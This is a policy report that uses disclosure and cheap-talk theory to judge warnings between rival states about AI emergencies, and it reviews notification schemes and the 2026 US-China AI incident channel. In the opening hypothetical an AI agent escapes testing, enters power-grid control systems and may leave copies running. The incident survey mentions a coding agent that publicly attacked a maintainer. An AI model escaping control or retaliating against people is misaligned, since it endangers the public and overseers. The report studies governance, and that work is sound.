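# Sorting AI emergencies by whether a rival state can verify a warning and whether it shares the hazard

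## Two questions to ask of any warning

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, through malfunction, misuse or theft. Such events cross borders easily, and the first government to learn of one is often not the only one that needs to know. A warning is a message from one state (the sender) telling another (the recipient) that an AI emergency has happened or may happen. Allies mostly need to know whom to call, but warnings between rivals are harder because the recipient has to ask why a competitor would tell it the truth. A line of communication, such as the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced with China in September 2026, does not solve that problem.

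How much a warning between rival states can achieve depends mainly on whether the recipient can check it and whether the danger threatens both states.

> A company in our country was testing an AI agent. On Tuesday the agent got out onto the internet and entered the control computers of power companies in both our countries. It can switch off substations. We have shut it down, and no copy is still running.

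(An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks on computers without a person approving each step.) The message contains four claims: that the event occurred, where it came from, how severe it is, and whether it is contained. The recipient is much more likely to be able to check some of these than others. The example and the judgments that follow are this report's own.

Occurrence is the easiest to verify. Engineers at the recipient's power companies can search their logs and, once they know what to look for, may have an answer within hours. Origin is harder. The sender can hand over the company's test records, but a state that wanted to pass off an attack as an accident could forge them, and network addresses identify the machines involved but not the intent. The recipient can partly verify severity. Its technicians can see which systems the agent reached, but they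 can test what it would have been able to do there only if the sender gives them a copy. Containment is the hardest to verify, because a copy might still be running on any computer that can run one, and the recipient can inspect only its own.

Each claim in a warning has to be judged separately. A claim is verifiable if the recipient can confirm it in time to act, from evidence that it holds or that the sender supplies, without relying on the sender's word. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, counted a seller's claim as verifiable if somebody could confirm it after the sale, since a warranty would then make a dishonest seller pay. No court enforces warranties between rival states, and later confirmation may come too late to help the recipient decide whether to disconnect its grid from the network. A claim must also be precise.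 In Grossman's examples, the number of oranges in a box is verifiable, but a claim that a product will "make the buyer happy" is not, and neither is a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can say what "best" means. Similarly, a warning that names an account, a file and an hour is precise enough to verify, while a warning that an agent is "extremely dangerous" is too vague.

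An event is detectable, as distinct from verifiable, if the recipient would discover it without a warning. Suppose the agent is in a power company's control computer but has switched nothing off. Nobody at the company is looking for it, and nobody would find it this month. Then a warning arrives that names a file, and an engineer confirms it within ten minutes. The event was undetected until the warning but verifiable after it. The reverse can also happen. If substations go dark, the recipient will notice without being told, but it may have no way to confirm the sender's claim that a botched test was the cause. Warnings help the recipient most in the first situation, because they tell it something new that it can confirm. If the recipient would have found the event anyway, a warning gains it some time.

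A shared hazard threatens the recipient as well as the sender, and it can be shared to different degrees. In the example, the agent is in both countries' grids, so the hazard is shared almost fully. If the agent had entered only the sender's power companies, the recipient would have little to fear from it and some reason to wonder about the sender's motives. The hazard would be partly shared if, for example, one country's substations were far more automated than the other's, giving that country far more to lose.

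### Four combinations and the theory each selects

Economists have developed two families of theory about messages from a better-informed party to a less-informed one. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the first to two papers from 1981, in which senders may withhold information but cannot lie about it. It traces the second, the theory of cheap talk, to two other papers from about the same time. Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. Wolitzky's graduate lecture slides, *Lecture 4* (2024), explain that a sender of cheap talk can choose from the same messages whatever the truth is, whereas the messages available to a sender of verifiable information depend on the truth. For example, a state can show a log of a break-in only if it has one. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019)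 studies both kinds of communication in one experimental design, keeping preferences and information the same and varying, among other things, whether the rules made information verifiable.

Crossing the two questions gives four combinations. The matching of theories to combinations is this report's own, though it follows the standard division.

| | Hazard shared, at least in part | Hazard not shared, interests opposed |
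|---|---|---|
| **Claim verifiable** | Disclosure theory. The sender usually wants the recipient to know and can prove it. The obstacles are delay and the cost of releasing evidence. | Disclosure theory. The recipient needs evidence and no trust. The doubt is whether the sender will come forward. |
| **Claim not verifiable** | Cheap-talk theory. Words carry some information, and more of it as interests converge. | Free words carry nothing. The sender needs a costly signal or a new means of proof. |

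The second question matters much less in the top row, where the recipient can verify the warning, than in the bottom row, where it can't. A log file that checks out is as credible from an enemy as from a friend, so the sender's motives affect only what it chooses to show. When the recipient can't verify a claim, it can judge the claim only by the sender's motives.

### Verifiable claims and unravelling

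The main result of disclosure theory is that, under certain conditions, a sender who could keep quiet will reveal everything. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman explained it with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller is not allowed to lie, but he can be as vague as he likes. If he says nothing, buyers assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", buyers assume there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers always assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, so he can do no better than state the true number.

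The same reasoning applies to a state that has had an accident and wants it to look mild. Suppose the recipient knows there has been an accident, and severity runs from 0 (trivial) to 1 (catastrophic). A sender whose accident was trivial gains by proving it. Once such senders have done so, the silent ones have worse accidents on average, so the recipient raises its estimate of their severity. A sender at 0.2 is now better off proving 0.2 than staying silent and being judged by that estimate. When it comes forward, the estimate rises again. This repeats until only a sender with the worst possible accident has nothing to gain by disclosing it, and the recipient can then infer the severity from its silence.

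Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for what he called a persuasion game, in which a salesman may report or conceal any fact he holds about his product but cannot misreport it. The salesman can always disclose everything, so in equilibrium (when neither side would gain by changing its own behaviour) concealment must leave him at least as well off as full disclosure would, whatever the facts are. The buyer's estimate of quality is therefore never lower than the full facts would support. Because the buyer is rational, those estimates must also be right on average, so they are never too high either, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing facts.

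Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to take in only some of the facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the least favourable one shown. A government with one evening to review a rival's evidence is in much the same position and could reasonably adopt the same rule.

### Where unravelling stops

All this assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know," an assumption Milgrom admitted was extreme. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye argued that company managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business, because shareholders cannot be sure the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can then pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon extended the analysis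 in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), and lecture slides from Duke University (2025) call the silent manager's advantage the "benefit of doubt".

A calculation with this report's own numbers shows how large the effect is. As before, the accident's severity lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the sender wants it to look mild. But there is now only a 75 per cent chance that the sender knows the severity, and a sender that doesn't know can only be silent. In equilibrium, an informed sender proves any severity below two thirds and stays silent about the worst third. Silence is then equally likely to come from an uninformed sender (average severity one half) or an informed one (average severity five sixths), so the recipient estimates the severity at two thirds. A sender that knows the severity is 0.9 therefore gains by staying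 silent. If the chance that the sender is informed rises to 96 per cent, an informed sender still hides the worst sixth of cases.

For AI emergencies, Dye's exception looks more like the normal case. The calculation assumed the recipient knew there had been an accident, but usually it does not know even that. On an ordinary day a rival's laboratories report no incident, almost always because there was none, so nobody infers the worst from the silence. But if the recipient has noticed something strange in its own networks, it has a reason to ask, and a refusal to answer starts to look bad. The unravelling argument therefore applies best to events that the recipient would partly discover by itself.

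The other thing that can stop unravelling is harm to the sender from disclosure. Evidence of a break-in may show the rival how the sender watches its own networks, or how good its AI systems are. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, a 2026 paper about evidence that goes stale, gives the textbook position that when disclosure harms senders, those below some threshold keep quiet.

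In the model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, any positive cost of certifying evidence rules out full disclosure. Senders certify fresh observations and keep quiet about old ones. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) uses a more general framework and finds that full disclosure can survive positive costs, especially when the cost varies or when outcomes have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Severe AI accidents may well have heavy tails, but too few have occurred to measure this.

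A warning may also come too late. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) studies when a sender releases dated evidence about a changing situation, and finds that the sender discloses bad evidence only once it is so old that it no longer lowers the receiver's opinion of the present. Applied to accidents, this would mean that a truthful, well-documented report arrives after the danger has passed.

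### Unverifiable claims and cheap talk

The recipient has only the sender's word that no copy is still running. Whether the recipient can rely on it depends on how closely the two sides agree about how the recipient should react. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this problem. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through the model's simplest version, which fits a warning about severity well.

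Let t be the true severity, a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely beforehand. The sender knows t and the recipient does not. The sender sends a message, which does not itself affect either side's payoff. The recipient then chooses a reaction a, where 0 means doing nothing and 1 means the most drastic measures it has. The recipient's payoff is −(a − t)², so it wants the reaction to match the severity, and doubling the error quadruples its loss. The sender's payoff is −(a − t − b)², so it wants a reaction higher than the recipient's ideal by b. Both sides know the size of this gap, which is called the bias.

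Complete honesty is impossible if the sender has any positive bias. If the recipient took every report at face value, a sender that saw severity t would report t + b and get exactly the reaction it wanted. The recipient can work this out, so it would stop taking reports at face value.

Cruder messages can still work. Suppose the sender has two, "mild" and "severe", with a border between them at t₁. On hearing "mild", the recipient knows only that severity is between 0 and t₁, so it reacts with the midpoint, t₁/2. On hearing "severe", it reacts with (1 + t₁)/2. When severity is exactly t₁, the sender must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would move the border. The reaction it wants, t₁ + b, must therefore be halfway between the recipient's two reactions, which gives t₁ = 1/2 − 2b.

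With b = 0.1, the border is at 0.3 and the two reactions are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender that sees a severity of 0.2 would like a reaction of 0.3. Saying "mild" gets it 0.15, which is a little too weak, and saying "severe" gets it 0.65, which is far too strong, so it tells the truth. The vagueness of "severe" keeps the sender honest, because the word covers such a wide range that using it for a small accident brings a stronger reaction than the sender wants.

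The border reaches zero when b = 1/4. At that bias or above, "severe" would cover every case, and no message conveys anything. When the bias is smaller, more than two messages may be possible. The indifference condition at each border makes each band of severity longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest band has length d, the total length of N bands is Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since d must be positive, N distinct messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Two messages need a bias below 1/4, three need one below 1/12 and four need one below 1/24.

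The condition determines only what is possible. There is always also an equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling, in which the recipient ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, says nothing useful. In the version with squared losses, both sides do better with more messages, so there is reason to expect them to settle on the most informative equilibrium, but they need to agree on what the words mean. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, points out that the names of football teams would work just as well. Rivals who have never agreed on what "severe" means may end up babbling even when their interests would allow informative warnings.

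Words carry no information when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. Wolitzky shows this for zero-sum games, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. He also lists a second case, in which the recipient chooses whether or not to act and the sender wants the same choice whatever the truth is. He adds that the zero-sum result does not extend to every pair of parties who merely rank the outcomes in opposite order. When interests coincide, complete honesty is an equilibrium.

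Talk can then help states act together as well as inform them. Dean gives the example of villagers who each benefit from a hunt only if everybody joins in. Each knows only their own cost of hunting, and for some the cost might be too high to make hunting worthwhile. Without communication, nobody hunts. If they first call out a non-binding "yes" or "no", they hunt whenever everybody says yes. An emergency has the same structure if two states can end it only by acting together, each inside its own networks.

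### How sharing sets the bias

The model takes the bias as given. To connect it with the question of shared hazard, something has to say where the bias comes from. The following formula is this report's own illustration and comes from none of the works cited. Let the sender's payoff be

−s(a − t)² + (1 − s)ka

where s is the weight the sender puts on the shared hazard, between 0 and 1, and k is its gain from a stronger reaction for reasons unrelated to the hazard. A rival might, for instance, be pleased to see the recipient shut down its own AI systems for a month. The first term pulls the sender towards the reaction that is right for the recipient and the second towards a stronger one. The sender's ideal reaction works out as t + (1 − s)k/(2s), so the bias is b = (1 − s)k/(2s), and apart from terms the reaction does not affect, the payoff has the same form as in the model above. The table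 sets k at 1/2.

| Weight on the shared hazard, s | Bias, b | Messages possible | Borders between them | Recipient's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 1 (no information) | none | 0.083 |
| 5/7 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.9 | 0.028 | 4 | 0.08, 0.28, 0.58 | 0.009 |

A sender that cares equally about the shared hazard and its own advantage conveys nothing about severity. Such a sender can truthfully say "we are in this too", but the recipient should still ignore how severe it says the hazard is. When s is 5/7, two distinct messages become possible, and the recipient's average error falls by more than half. Four messages become possible once s passes 6/7. The exact figures depend on the choice of k and the shape of the payoffs, and are not estimates about real governments. The broader result is that the hazard has to be shared quite strongly before words alone are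 useful for conveying severity, and that a smaller k helps as much as a larger s. A sender with nothing to gain from the recipient's alarm is believable even if the hazard is shared only modestly.

So far the sender has wanted too strong a reaction. A state reporting its own accident more often wants too weak a one: it would like the recipient to stay calm and not to retaliate or ask for inspections. In the formula k is then negative, and so is the bias. Dean's slides use a sender of this type, and the border between the two messages moves to the other side of the middle. With k = −1/2 and s = 5/7 the bias is −0.1 and the border is at 0.7. (The limits on the number of messages are the same, with the size of b in place of b.)

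The meaning of the two words now depends on the sender's known bias. From a sender known to exaggerate, "severe" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, and "mild" is the more precise message. From a sender known to minimise, "mild" covers everything from 0 to 0.7, so the recipient learns little from it, while "severe" means at least 0.7. A recipient who knows the sender's bias should therefore give the most weight to messages that go against it. If a state would much rather keep its accident quiet but still calls it severe, that single word is a fairly exact report.

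Severity is a matter of degree, so it is easy to distort slightly, but some other claims in a warning have only two possible answers. Wolitzky shows in a small example that a sender with a modest bias can still be honest when the truth comes in separate steps, because the sender cannot exaggerate by just a little. With the same payoffs, if the only possibilities are that nothing has happened (0) and that a disaster has (1), the sender stays honest up to a bias of 1/2, twice the limit for severity on a continuous scale. In the illustration with k = 1/2, that requires an s of only 1/3. This calculation is again the report's own, but it suggests that a rival's bare statement that something has happened may be credible even when its account of how bad things are is not.

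Talk can sometimes convey more than a single message does. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that a long exchange of free messages can improve on the standard model for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35, a range that includes values at which a single message is useless. This favors a conversation over a one-line notice if the emergency leaves time for one. A second informed party can also help. Wolitzky describes a case in which two senders both report honestly because the recipient will punish any disagreement between their reports with an action that both dislike, though he notes that this assumption is not necessarily realistic.

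Comparisons can also be more believable than absolute claims. Wolitzky gives an example, taken from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller who wants to sell one of two goods and does not care which. The buyer has no reason to believe praise for either good, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, a rival that wants to alarm the recipient, and does not care what the alarm is about, might still be believable when it says which of two weaknesses is more urgent. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because even the slightest preference for one good would give the seller a reason to lie.

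### Whether sending is free

Cheap-talk theory applies only if the sender can send the message without effort or loss, so when a claim can't be verified, a third question is whether the message is a costly signal. A costly signal is a message that the recipient believes because a sender without the claimed information would not find it worth sending. The MIT lecture uses the standard example of education. Any applicant can tell an employer "I am a good worker", so saying it isn't evidence, but if a degree is harder work for bad workers than for good ones, having one can be.

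A government's admission of its own accident can work in this way. It embarrasses the government, invites claims for damages and shows a rival that the safeguards at a leading laboratory failed. But a loss to the sender is not enough to make a message believable. The conditions given here are this report's own reasoning. Let c be the sender's loss from making the admission. Let g be what the sender gains from the recipient's reaction whether or not the accident is real, for example because the recipient takes its own systems offline. Let h be the further harm that the reaction spares the sender if the accident is real. A sender with no accident stays silent if c is greater than g, and a sender with a real one speaks up if c is less than g + h. The admission is therefore informative when c lies between g and g + h.

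The second condition depends on whether the hazard is shared. If the danger does not threaten the sender, or the recipient can do nothing about it, h is zero, and there is no loss that an honest sender would accept and a dishonest one would refuse. The two can still be told apart if the accident is detectable. An honest sender will then be embarrassed anyway and loses little by speaking first, while a sender that invents an accident takes on a disgrace it could have avoided. The warning is therefore easier for the honest sender to give, just as a degree is easier for a good worker to earn.

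Several models combine talk with costly signals. Kartik, in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, extends the Sobel and Crawford model so that the sender can also signal by wasting resources. His work on lying costs covers cases between cheap talk and proof, in which a sender can lie but loses something by doing so. Damage to a reputation that a state needs for its next warning would be one such loss. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models in which a state signals its willingness to fight. In its version, a state that may soon gain a decisive advantage through powerful AI instead tries to signal that it would not use the advantage against its rival's sovereignty, so that the rival does not attack first. If the state later exploits its advantage anyway, its payoff depends partly on the signal it sent.

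Many warnings do the sender no such harm. The sender loses little by accusing a third country, or by telling a rival that the rival's own systems are unsafe. Even in an honest admission, only some of the claims hurt the sender. In the message about the power companies, the sender harms itself by admitting that the agent got out and that it came from a company on its soil. It loses nothing by adding that no copy is still running, which is the claim it would most like the recipient to believe. A recipient with good reason to accept the confession still has to treat that reassurance as something the sender could say just as easily if it were false.

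## What existing notification schemes sort by

Governments have long promised to warn one another about certain emergencies, and each promise needs a rule for which events it covers. The rules for nuclear accidents and epidemics are the best developed, and people now designing schemes for AI borrow from both. None of these rules uses the terms introduced above, so it is this report's own judgement whether each one tests for a shared hazard, for claims the recipient could verify, both or neither.

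### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On Monday morning a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear power station on the Swedish coast more than 1,000 kilometres away. The managers suspected a leak and evacuated most of the staff, but found nothing wrong with their reactors. Other Swedish monitoring stations also recorded a rise in radiation, the mix of radioactive particles pointed to a damaged reactor core, and the wind had come from the south-east. When Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow, Soviet officials said they knew of no accident. At nine that evening, about 67 hours after the explosion, the Soviet government admitted in a brief televised statement that an accident had damaged a reactor. It gave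 no figures for the release.

By then the Swedes had worked out for themselves that an accident had happened and roughly where, but they could not tell how bad it was at the site or whether it was over. The American news agency United Press International reported 2,000 deaths, while the Soviet government admitted to two. (About thirty people died from the explosion and radiation sickness in the first months.) No foreign government could verify either figure at the site, so officials elsewhere in Europe who had to decide whether to keep cattle indoors relied on their own instruments.

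Five months later, on 26 September 1986, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear body, adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under Article 1, the convention applies when an accident at a reactor or another listed civil or military facility has released radioactive material or is likely to, and the release has crossed or could cross a border in a way that could matter for safety in another state. The state responsible must then notify the states that the release may physically affect "forthwith", either directly or through the agency. Article 5 lists the information it must supply, including the time and place, the assumed cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather and the expected course of events.

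The duty to notify other states of a nuclear accident depends almost entirely on whether they share the hazard. A meltdown that stays inside the containment building creates no duty to notify, however bad it is for the people working there. The same test determines who receives the warning, because the duty is owed to the states in the path of the release.

The convention does not test whether the recipient can verify a warning, and it gives the recipient no right of inspection. This matters less for radiation, because a release that crosses a border leaves particles that the recipient can collect and measure. The recipient can therefore confirm the occurrence of most events that meet the convention's test for a shared hazard. Other hazards may not leave such evidence. A stolen copy of an AI model, for example, can cross a border without leaving anything that a monitoring station would detect.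 Even with radiation, the recipient can measure only what has already arrived. It depends on the sender to explain the cause and likely course of the accident, and the sender has to answer further questions only as far as is "reasonably practicable".

### The International Health Regulations

Epidemics are harder to define in advance, because a new disease may look at first like a few odd cases of an old one. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, deal with this through a short questionnaire. Governments adopted the present version in 2005, after Chinese authorities had been slow to report the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in 2002 and 2003. Annex 2 puts four questions to a government that has found a suspicious outbreak:

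1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. The 2005 text also requires notification of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype, regardless of the answers.

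Only the third question tests whether other states share the hazard, and an outbreak can be notifiable without meeting it, since two yeses are enough and a serious and unexpected outbreak already has them. The fourth asks how other governments are likely to react, which is an odd criterion because their reaction is the main reason a government might prefer to keep quiet. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, with genetic sequences that any laboratory could check, and within days many countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. In the terms of the cheap-talk model, the sender was biased because it wanted a milder reaction than the recipients chose. This bias did not make the warning less believable, since the claim was verifiable, but it did make sending a warning less attractive to the next government.

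The four questions don't cover whether anyone else could confirm the report, which the regulations deal with afterwards through a set procedure. Article 9 lets WHO take account of reports from other sources, such as newspapers, doctors or foreign laboratories. It also obliges states to pass on evidence of risks they find outside their own territory, for instance in travellers arriving from abroad. Sweden did much the same in April 1986, though it had no duty to do so. Under Article 10, WHO then asks the state concerned to verify the report, and the state has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information it has. If the state refuses WHO's offer to assess the event jointly, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the risk is large enough.

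The covid pandemic was the hardest test of this procedure. WHO picked up reports of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day. Chinese officials replied on 3 January with a count of 44 patients, but did not confirm until 20 January that the disease spread from person to person. The request quickly established that there was an outbreak, but was much less useful for finding out how serious it was. WHO had no right to enter the country, so it had to ask for verification from the government whose account was in doubt.

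Such a request still removes the benefit of the doubt that Dye's silent managers enjoyed, because once WHO has named a city and a disease, a government that does not answer can no longer appear to have nothing to report. For AI, nobody has a standing right to collect outside reports of an accident at a rival's laboratory and ask the government concerned to confirm or deny them.

### A framework designed for AI incidents

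*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to write a comparable rule for AI. It compares AI laws with reporting rules in health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, draws up 27 candidate tests and reduces them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in sequence. The assessor then marks the incident "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if it calls only for sharing information or offering support, and "discard" if it needs no international response. The last column of the table is this report's interpretation.

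| Criterion | What the assessor asks | What it tests for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help cause the incident, and how sure is that? | The assessor's own certainty |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this field, as many exclude the military? | Neither |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did somebody extract model weights? Did the developer lose control? | Neither; it takes sharing for granted |
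| 4. Pattern | Does the incident have the same root cause as earlier ones? | Neither |
| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic? | Neither |
| 6. Cross-border propagation | Does containment require international coordination? | Sharing |
| 7. Irreversible cross-border harm | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? | Sharing |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a failure that affects other systems or countries? | Sharing, in part |

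The third criterion borrows from the health regulations' list of diseases that governments must always report. Its triggers apply before anybody has come to harm, because by the time harm shows it may be too late to act, and because the developer who sees the trigger usually can't see the damage. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with California's SB 53, which counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only after death, injury or property damage. But an incident that meets the third criterion skips the questions about borders, so a domestic thief who keeps a stolen model on one computer would set off international escalation just as one who sells it abroad would. That is reasonable if such hazards nearly always spread, which is also the assumption behind the smallpox rule.

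The paper applied the framework to ten documented incidents. Five were classed as "escalate": the state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, the mass production of sexualised fake images with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, influence operations funded by Russian military intelligence, and the seeding of AI training data with Russian disinformation. Two were classed as "alert": an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its contribution. The other three were discarded: an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting.

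Of these cases, the ricin case is the most instructive for warnings between states. It was excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI played any part, although AI help with such a weapon would have triggered immediate escalation. The exclusion therefore depended on a fact the sender could not verify. A rule for rivals might work better if it let a state send an unconfirmed claim, marked as such, because the recipient may have the missing evidence.

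Two of the escalations rest on judgement. Single episodes of the fake images and the psychological harm were too minor to count, and qualified only when many were grouped together. Even so, neither case reached "severe" in any one category of harm on the researchers' numerical scale. Ten incidents assessed by the framework's own designers cannot show how often another assessor would reach the same answers.

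The chatbot case also shows a limit of any test for whether states share a hazard. Gomez and colleagues point out that a continuous, worldwide harm always meets the cross-border criteria. A rule that relied on those criteria alone would trigger a permanent alarm. They suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud.

No criterion covers whether a second government could confirm what the first one reports. The paper comes closest when it discusses who can detect what. For most kinds of AI incident, developers hold almost all the early evidence and have the least reason to report it. The Russian influence operations were an exception, since intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found them, and data from AI companies would not have revealed the pattern. A regulator can make reports compulsory and demand records, but a rival state can do neither,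 so it needs evidence it can check from outside.

### The proposal for a channel between Washington and Beijing

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a scheme specifically for rivals. It would be a voluntary line between civilian agencies for urgent technical notices. The State Department might run the American side with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main technical contact with the leading AI companies. The Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese side with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI.

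They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The channel would cover incidents that pose shared risks, such as loss of control, misuse by non-state groups, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. Clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state would go elsewhere, and the two governments would not use the channel to argue about attribution or exchange intelligence.

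So the proposal sorts by whether the hazard is shared, and it does so more openly than the other schemes. It also favours verifiable claims without requiring them, because a factual technical notice gives engineers something to look for. The exclusion of state-attributed incidents is difficult to apply, because the recipient often can't check in the first hours whether a state was behind an incident. In the case of the agent in the power companies' computers, the sender calls it an accident and the recipient suspects an attack, and the two governments need to talk because they disagree about whether the exclusion applies. The proposal works best if "state-attributed" means that a government has already reached a firm conclusion, so that every incident of unknown origin remains in scope. The word "clearly" in Elmgren and Koh's text suggests that they intend something like this.

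An earlier proposal had a wider scope. In 2024 Lawfare, a publication on national security law, published an argument for an AI hotline that included a case in which China learns that a third country's laboratory has built an advanced system that is behaving strangely and seeking access to critical infrastructure. China would be reporting someone else's accident and so would face no embarrassment, but both China and the country it warned would be in danger.

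### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The channel that the two governments have agreed to create began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when the leaders agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). According to Elmgren and Koh, the two sides differed in emphasis from the start. China's Foreign Ministry announced a dialogue, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups and expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks. The talks took longer to arrange. On 4 September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks devoted solely to AI since Trump's return to office.

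Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two countries to move "from opaque to more transparency", ABC News (2026) reported in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that American officials had kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

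Acceptance came within the week, at the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two accounts. The American text establishes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text calls these the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The Americans expected the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese expected it "in" November.

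"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese version did not, and neither did Xinhua's announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference is harmless if "super intelligence" and "AI" mean the same thing. But taken literally, superintelligence means a system far beyond human ability, and a channel reserved for accidents with such systems would cover much less than one for AI in general. Neither text defined "incident", which matters more than the choice between these two terms.

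Bessent described the arrangement again in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also said the countries' interests would "not always coincide". China's public summary of the agreement did not list such areas of work.

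A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify what would count as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". As of early December neither government appears to have published a threshold, a staffing plan or a list of duties.

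Bessent's remarks come closest to setting a threshold. In September he spoke of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of serious incidents involving the notifying country's own models. The first description sorts incidents by severity, and the second adds the model's origin. Neither requires that the hazard be shared or that the other country be able to verify the warning, although talk of common threats assumes a shared hazard. Read strictly, the November version would cover an accident with an American model that endangered only Americans, but it might leave out an accident in a third country that endangered both the United States and its rival.

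### Whether the channel will help

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks a US-China alert mechanism can work without strategic trust, provided both countries acknowledge that they are vulnerable. Sun told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that agreed contact points and ways of classifying incidents would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. This is persuasive for facts, because an engineer who finds the file that a notice describes doesn't need to trust the government that sent the notice. But the recipient can't look up intentions, and a shared danger makes a rival's word reliable only if the danger outweighs what the rival stands to gain.

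Elmgren and Koh favor a voluntary channel partly because it commits neither government to anything and is cheap to set up. Their main worry for the United States is that China might demand concessions in return for taking part. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear roughly the same things, and they see signs of this in both countries. Xi has repeatedly called for systems of risk warning and emergency response, and China's 2025 national emergency plan put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In Washington, Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model appears to have made the administration take the risks of frontier AI more seriously.

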